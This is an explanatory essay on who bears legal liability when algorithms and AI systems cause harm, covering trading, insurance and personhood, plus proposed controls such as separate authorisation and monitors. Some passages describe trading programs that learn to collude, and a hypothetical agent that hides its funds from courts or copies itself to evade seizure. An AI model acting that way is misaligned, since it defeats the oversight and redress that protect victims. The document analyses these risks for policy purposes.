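| People and software work so closely that nobody can say which of them erred | Journalists and software wrongly accuse a company | The producer first, which can then recover shares from the others |
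| Many algorithms each work correctly but cause damage together | The flash crash of 2010 | A fund financed by the industry |

K1 was a trading computer that scanned online sources to judge investors' mood and predict the price of US stock futures. The Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan invested in it through the broker Raffaele Costa. K1 did well in simulations but regularly lost money in real trading. On 14 February 2018 it lost over $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Li claimed $23 million in damages, in what Beckers and Teubner call the first known lawsuit over investment losses caused by an autonomous algorithm's decisions.

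Beckers and Teubner argue that under current law Li has no claim if Costa did his own job properly, because nobody is liable for a mere machine failure. They would treat K1 as Costa's agent, so that its breach of duty counted as his. But a court would still need a standard of care for K1, because a loss alone does not establish a breach, and a human fund manager who had placed the same order as K1 would be liable only if the decision was careless. They call the order unlawful without saying what was wrong with it.

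According to press reports from 2019, Li accused Costa's firm of exaggerating what K1 could do, which the firm denied. A court can judge that accusation by looking at what Costa told his client, even if no one understands why K1 traded as it did.

Alder and Birch fit the third situation best. Under the proposal, trading firms would pay into a fund according to their market share, and a regulator could order them to change their systems, for example by slowing them down. With the fund, investors would not have to search for a culprit. Beckers and Teubner think that search was futile after the flash crash, though they treat one trader's fake orders as the trigger more readily than the official reconstruction does.

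But their fund would pay only where the algorithms' combined behaviour breached a legal duty, because they don't want it to cover ordinary market losses. Alder's and Birch's programs breached no such duty, so under present law the investors would probably get nothing. Someone would first have to make this kind of collusion unlawful, as with Hilbert's questions.

### How blame, liability and deterrence come apart

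Much of the dispute is about blame, but the investors may care more about getting their money back, and future investors may care more about whether the next firm will be more careful. Small changes to the example show how these three concerns differ. Suppose that collusion earns Alder an extra $10 million, and that under any new law there would be a 30% chance of someone proving it.

| Version of the case | Is anyone at Alder to blame? | Is Alder liable? | Does the law deter Alder? |
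|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspects collusion, and no law forbids it | No | No | No |
| An engineer discovers it and leaves the program running | Yes | No | No |
| Nobody suspects it, but a new law makes firms repay the extra profit | No | Yes | No |
| The law adds a $40 million fine, so Alder tests and corrects the program before launch | No | No, as it has done no harm | Yes |

In the third version, the expected cost is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. Alder does better by not looking for the problem, although it will have to repay the investors if someone proves the collusion. An executive who cancelled the test for that reason would deserve blame as well. In the last version, the expected cost is 30% of $50 million, or $15 million, which is more than the collusion would earn.

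A responsibility gap in the philosophers' sense can therefore remain open while the law protects investors quite well. Closing the gap may also achieve little. Even if Alder's engineers sincerely took responsibility, as Goetze recommends, managers who expected no penalty could still tell them not to change the program.

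## Laws and proposals that give someone something to lose

The threat of a fine or lawsuit makes a deployment safer only if it worries someone who can delay the launch, pay for a test or switch the system off. Lawmakers and researchers disagree about who that should be. Some would put a named manager or doctor at risk, and others the firm or its insurer. Some would impose conditions on the software, and a few would let the software own assets that a court could seize.

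### A named senior manager

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and extended it to most other financial firms in 2019. Each firm must give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority can fine or ban that manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

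The PRA has already used the regime against someone in charge of software. In 2023 it fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system that left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators had also fined the bank £48.65 million, which its shareholders bore. Citigroup's fines over its mistaken $444 billion order also fell on the firm.

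Applying the regime to AI is harder because many people may share responsibility for one tool. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to focus on the head of operations, who usually runs a firm's technology, and the chief risk officer. But the manager in charge of insurance claims is also responsible for how an AI tool treats claimants, and probably can't avoid that responsibility by blaming the IT department. The FCA and the PRA have told Parliament that firms do not need a separate senior manager for AI.

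The law firm Addleshaw Goddard imagines a manager who approves a tool after a successful pilot, knowing that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly and that the safeguards are imperfect. The tool cuts the average wait for a decision from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm says there are strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but that the matter is arguable under the current rules.

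Whether a manager took reasonable steps should depend largely on what the pilot measured. If a tool fails 5% of customers, the chance that it fails none of the first 100 is about 0.6%. A pilot of that size would almost certainly have exposed the problem if anyone had checked how customers fared as well as how quickly they got an answer. A manager who looked only at speed therefore has a weak claim to have taken reasonable steps. The claim is much stronger if she checked outcomes but the pilot happened to include only simple cases, provided that she kept monitoring the tool and acted on the first complaints.

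British MPs asked for clearer rules in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). They wanted regulators to drop their "wait and see" approach and run stress tests for AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). After hearing that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools, they also asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how well such managers must understand the systems they oversee.

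The FCA's response was more modest. In July it published the Mills Review, its commissioned study of AI in retail finance, which left the regime unchanged, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review*. On 19 October it published examples of good and poor practice, which create no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains. The FCA expects senior managers to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help if needed. It found that some firms had deployed tools before deciding who was in charge of them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA's advice is sensible, but examples cannot settle whether a regulator could punish the manager in the 5% case.

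A manager whose own career is at stake has a reason to ask for tests before launch. She also has a reason to collect paperwork proving she asked, or to reject a useful tool because she would bear the risk while customers got most of the benefit. The regime also does not cover everyone who gives people financial information. General-purpose chatbots that do so fall outside the FCA's rules, and only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse after acting on a chatbot's advice, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

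The Mills Review sorts AI tools into five levels of autonomy, according to Mondaq's *The Mills Review*. At the lowest level a person operates the tool, at the fourth a person approves what it has prepared, and at the fifth a person only watches. The law firm Travers Smith warns in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that accountability becomes hard to demonstrate once people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. Lawsuits against American health insurers suggest that an approval can involve very little scrutiny.

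### Doctors who sign denials

Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the condition, may make those decisions. Software may still help, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data.

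In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna were signing denials without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx compared claims with lists of accepted diagnoses and sent the mismatches to the doctors, who rejected them in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for low-cost procedures, and that patients had already received the care.

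Patients sued Cigna. A federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025, and the company is still fighting it, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

Signing batches this quickly would be hard to reconcile with SB 1120, but the law sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer might try to comply by having doctors sign only slightly more slowly. If regulators insisted on a real review, rejecting a claim would cost the insurer more. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, five minutes of a doctor's time costs $12.50, so for the cheapest tests, paying the claim would cost less than rejecting it properly. The insurer would then save money by programming PxDx to approve those claims.

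The other prominent case concerns nH Predict, a tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, so his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

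According to naviHealth's internal documents, its 2023 target was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool predicted. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though the company presumably measured it across many patients. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Like Wells Fargo's staff, they had something to lose, but they risked it by departing from the software's prediction rather than by following it too closely.

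The 90% error rate that the lawsuit attributes to the tool, often repeated in news reports, is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other denials could be much lower. But even a very high error rate would cost an insurer little if so few people appealed. If a wrongful denial saves the insurer $10,000, and 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of them win, the insurer can expect to give back $18 per denial. Across all private Medicare plans, patients appealed about 12% of denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. At those rates, the insurer would give back about $1,000 of the $10,000.

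In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the families' contract claims proceed because they concern UnitedHealth's own promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how nH Predict was built, whether it was meant to replace doctors, and what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth. Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether the families can represent a class of patients. The families in the named cases paid about $220,000 between them, a trivial sum for UnitedHealth, but a class action would multiply the amount at stake.

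SB 1120 would probably not have helped the Lokkens even if they had lived in California, because federal law governs private Medicare plans. Federal rules in force since 2024 require those plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a qualified professional review any denial based on medical necessity.

### The moral crumple zone

Requiring a human signature may also put the wrong person at risk. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term **moral crumple zone** for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. In her comparison, the nearest human shields the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash.

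One of her examples is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made serious mistakes, but they had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally flew the plane there, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings.

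In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for when Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. Investigators said she had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was clearly at fault, but her job was to stay alert for hours while almost never having to intervene, and people are known to do this badly.

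Cigna's doctors could have refused to sign, so they had more control than a naviHealth employee who faced discipline for approving extra days. At both companies, someone more senior decided how much time a review should take or how closely staff should follow a prediction. A rule that punishes only the person who signs doesn't change that decision, and it may suit the company, which can replace the person and keep the target. The British regime has an advantage because it applies to managers who can change a target or hire more reviewers.

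### Europe's new law on defective software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by defective products even if nobody was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous version, from 1985, covered software. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free open-source software developed outside a business.

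The injured person still has to prove a defect, harm and a link between them. But once she presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts it. A company that still controls its software through updates cannot escape liability just because the defect appeared after the sale.

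According to the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

| Loss caused by defective software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A teenager develops a medically recognised mental illness | Yes |
| A program deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| A program deletes a company's customer records | No, because the data are for professional use |
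| An investor sells shares at the bottom of a crash | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A user loses his savings to an advertised scam | No, for the same reason |
| A woman never sees a job ad that men see | No, because discrimination alone does not count |

Most victims of trading programs, pricing software and advertising systems lose money or opportunities, so the directive does little for them. It gives the maker of a medical app or a household robot a strong reason to test before launch, but a trading firm can largely ignore it. Victims can still sue under other laws, such as those on discrimination, but without the directive's easier rules of proof.

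A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those other claims. It was not limited to injury and damaged property, and under certain conditions it would have let courts presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 but announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw it because it saw no prospect of agreement. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a wider regulatory retreat, along with the delay of much enforcement of the EU's AI Act to 2027 and 2028.

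### California's ban on blaming the machine

Medsker and Virmani also think the word "autonomous" misleads people. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that attributes a failure to its system's "autonomous" behaviour evokes the philosophers' meaning, and so draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions.

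Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that somebody else was at fault.

AB 316 therefore removes one excuse without creating a new duty. Two trading firms whose programs learned to collude could not blame the programs, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the collusion was illegal. The law probably has little effect on deployment decisions, since a company would already have been unwise to rely on such an excuse. It may matter more when a developer and a deployer are both defendants, because they will have to argue about each other's conduct instead of blaming the machine.

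### Firms that cannot pay

A company also has little reason to fear a judgment much larger than its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this **judgment-proof problem** in 1986. Someone who can't pay in full treats a large harm like a small one, so they take too little care and do too many risky things.

Suppose a start-up sells an agent that pays other companies' bills. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent will cause $50 million in losses. Independent approval of large payments would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.1%. Expected losses would fall by $450,000, so the approvals are worth having. But the start-up has only $2 million to lose, and its own expected loss would fall by just $18,000, so it doesn't introduce them. It would need assets of about $22 million before the approvals saved it as much as they cost.

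Doubling the damages would change nothing, because the start-up would already lose everything. A large company can put itself in a similar position by running a risky system through a subsidiary with little money. Meta, whose staff weighed settlements against income from scam ads, is different because it could easily pay.

Lawmakers can respond by requiring a minimum amount of capital, requiring insurance, making customers or parent companies share the liability, or ordering the safeguard directly. Direct orders work even on a firm with no assets, but the regulator has to know which safeguard to demand.

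### Insurers that charge for risk or refuse it

If the start-up had to insure against the full $50 million, an insurer would need to charge at least $500,000 a year without the approvals and $50,000 with them. The start-up would then spend $200,000 on approvals to save $450,000 in premiums. Liability alone could not create this incentive, because the start-up would never have had to pay the $50 million.

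This works only if the insurer can check that the approvals exist and that someone carries them out. If every customer pays the same premium, insurance makes the problem worse, because even the start-up's own $2 million is now safe.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies and to sell cover for it in others. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by mistakes by AI tools.

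An insurance exclusion affects large and small firms differently. A bank that loses its cover has to bear the whole risk, and may delay a deployment to test the system more thoroughly. The start-up with $2 million may carry on as before, and its victims lose the insurer that would have paid them.

Insurers also have good reason to worry about many customers using the same model. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% annual chance of a claim, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and set its premiums accordingly. If all 1,000 use one model with one hidden fault, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer, making it judgment-proof too.

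### Approving and checking the product

Jakob Thomä of the 2° Investing Initiative, a research organisation, argues that financial law mostly regulates people. Under the EU's "prudent person principle", for example, insurers may invest only in assets whose risks they can identify and manage. Thomä proposes a matching "prudent algorithm principle", which he compares to aviation, where safety requires a sound plane as well as a sober pilot.

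Under his principle, a firm would have to identify the outcome each algorithm informs, how the algorithm could threaten public goals such as financial stability, how the firm will audit it, and what fail-safe will limit the damage. The firm would also be legally liable for the results. For the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010, the outcome was the sale, and the threat was that the program sold faster whenever trading volume rose. The firm could have audited it by running it on data from a volatile day, and a minimum price would have been an obvious fail-safe. Before starting the program, someone would have had to consider the price and sign a document saying they had.

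Thomä does not ask regulators to approve each algorithm in advance, as they do with medicines. Pre-approval would let a regulator stop a dangerous program before anyone lost money, and a firm could not simply decide it could afford the fines. But it suits products that stay the same after approval. The danger in the 2010 selling program lay in the client's settings, so a regulator who approved the program would have missed it unless the approval also limited those settings.

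Approving programs one at a time would also miss harms that arise only when several programs interact, such as learned collusion. Thomä leaves it to supervisors to look for correlations across firms, but expects each firm to consider the possibility too.

For an AI agent, somebody can approve individual actions as well as the product. DeBardeleben wants one component to propose an action and another to authorise it. He also says an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, refuse to act when its authority is unclear, and prefer actions that people can reverse. It should have no access to the switch that stops it. He wants operators to test the whole arrangement by giving it a risky change and seeing whether the monitor catches it. He thinks a modest model with tight limits may be safer than a better one with broad access and poor records.

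These controls work only if the deployer accepts that they slow the agent down. If the bill-paying agent sends 1,000 payments a day for approval and each takes five minutes to check, that is about 83 hours of work a day. If the owner gives the job to one person, that person will sign off with little checking, much as Cigna's doctors did. It would be better to let small, reversible payments through and require approval only for the few that could do serious damage.

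### Records of failures and near misses

Both approvals and insurance depend on knowing how often systems fail. The FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This should produce many reports, because AI is widely used in finance. In a survey that the FCA and the Bank of England published in October 2026, 86% of 196 financial firms reported using AI. Of the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions.

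Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. But a firm that records one also creates evidence for a future lawsuit, so heavy liability can discourage honest records. Since the 1970s, American aviation has dealt with this by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. AI regulators could offer similar protection to firms that report near misses, while keeping full liability for harm.

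Some harms show up only in records that cover many people. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) discusses an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to predict who needed extra help. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. No individual patient could have discovered this, and a doctor looking at one score would have seen nothing odd. Agyei proposes that hospitals assign responsibility for monitoring such systems and investigating incidents, and that they tell patients what went wrong and how to seek redress. Not all of these proposed duties exist in law.

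### Software with assets of its own

All these remedies require a person or company to hold responsible, and some agents might not have one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then harms someone. Other agents might be built from code that volunteers around the world contributed, so that nobody could trace a responsible party.

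Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest borrowing from maritime law. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the victims. The court doesn't need to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or order its software to stop. They regard legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so an agent could be open to sanctions without having a right to vote. The agent would need a fixed identity, such as an entry in a register, so that a court could identify it.

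Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to the animals of medieval English law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*. Owners are responsible for their dogs, whether harmless or dangerous, and the researchers would make owners responsible for most AI systems in the same way. Foxes are ownerless but tolerable, like a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice. Wolves are ownerless and dangerous, and the researchers want to keep AI agents of this kind away from anything important. For the few agents that are truly untraceable, Jordi Weinstock, one of the researchers, suggests liability like a corporation's, backed by industry insurance pools or public compensation funds.

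The magazine describes the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI owned those agents, so in the researchers' terms they were dangerous dogs that had escaped.

Forfeiture could deter some agents directly. An agent that maximises its bank balance counts any fine taken from that balance as a loss, even if it has no career or reputation to protect. But the fine would have to arrive within the period the agent is optimising over, and the agent would profit from hiding its money before a court could find it, the kind of evasion that worries DeBardeleben. Ships are easier to arrest because they are large and exist in only one place, whereas an agent can copy itself and move its funds in seconds.

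Critics also worry that legal personality would protect the people behind AI systems more than it would restrain the systems. After the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI systems as legal persons. An owner might welcome legal personality because of the judgment-proof problem. A company could give an agent $50,000 of its own and let it trade. If the agent caused $2 million in losses, its victims would recover 2.5% of their losses, and the company would keep any profits it had already withdrawn.

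Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the owner liable even when the agent has legal personality, so that victims could sue both. They could also refuse to register an agent unless it held enough capital or insurance to cover the harm it might do. But some person or company would have to supply that money, and in most cases victims could sue them without the law treating the agent as a person.
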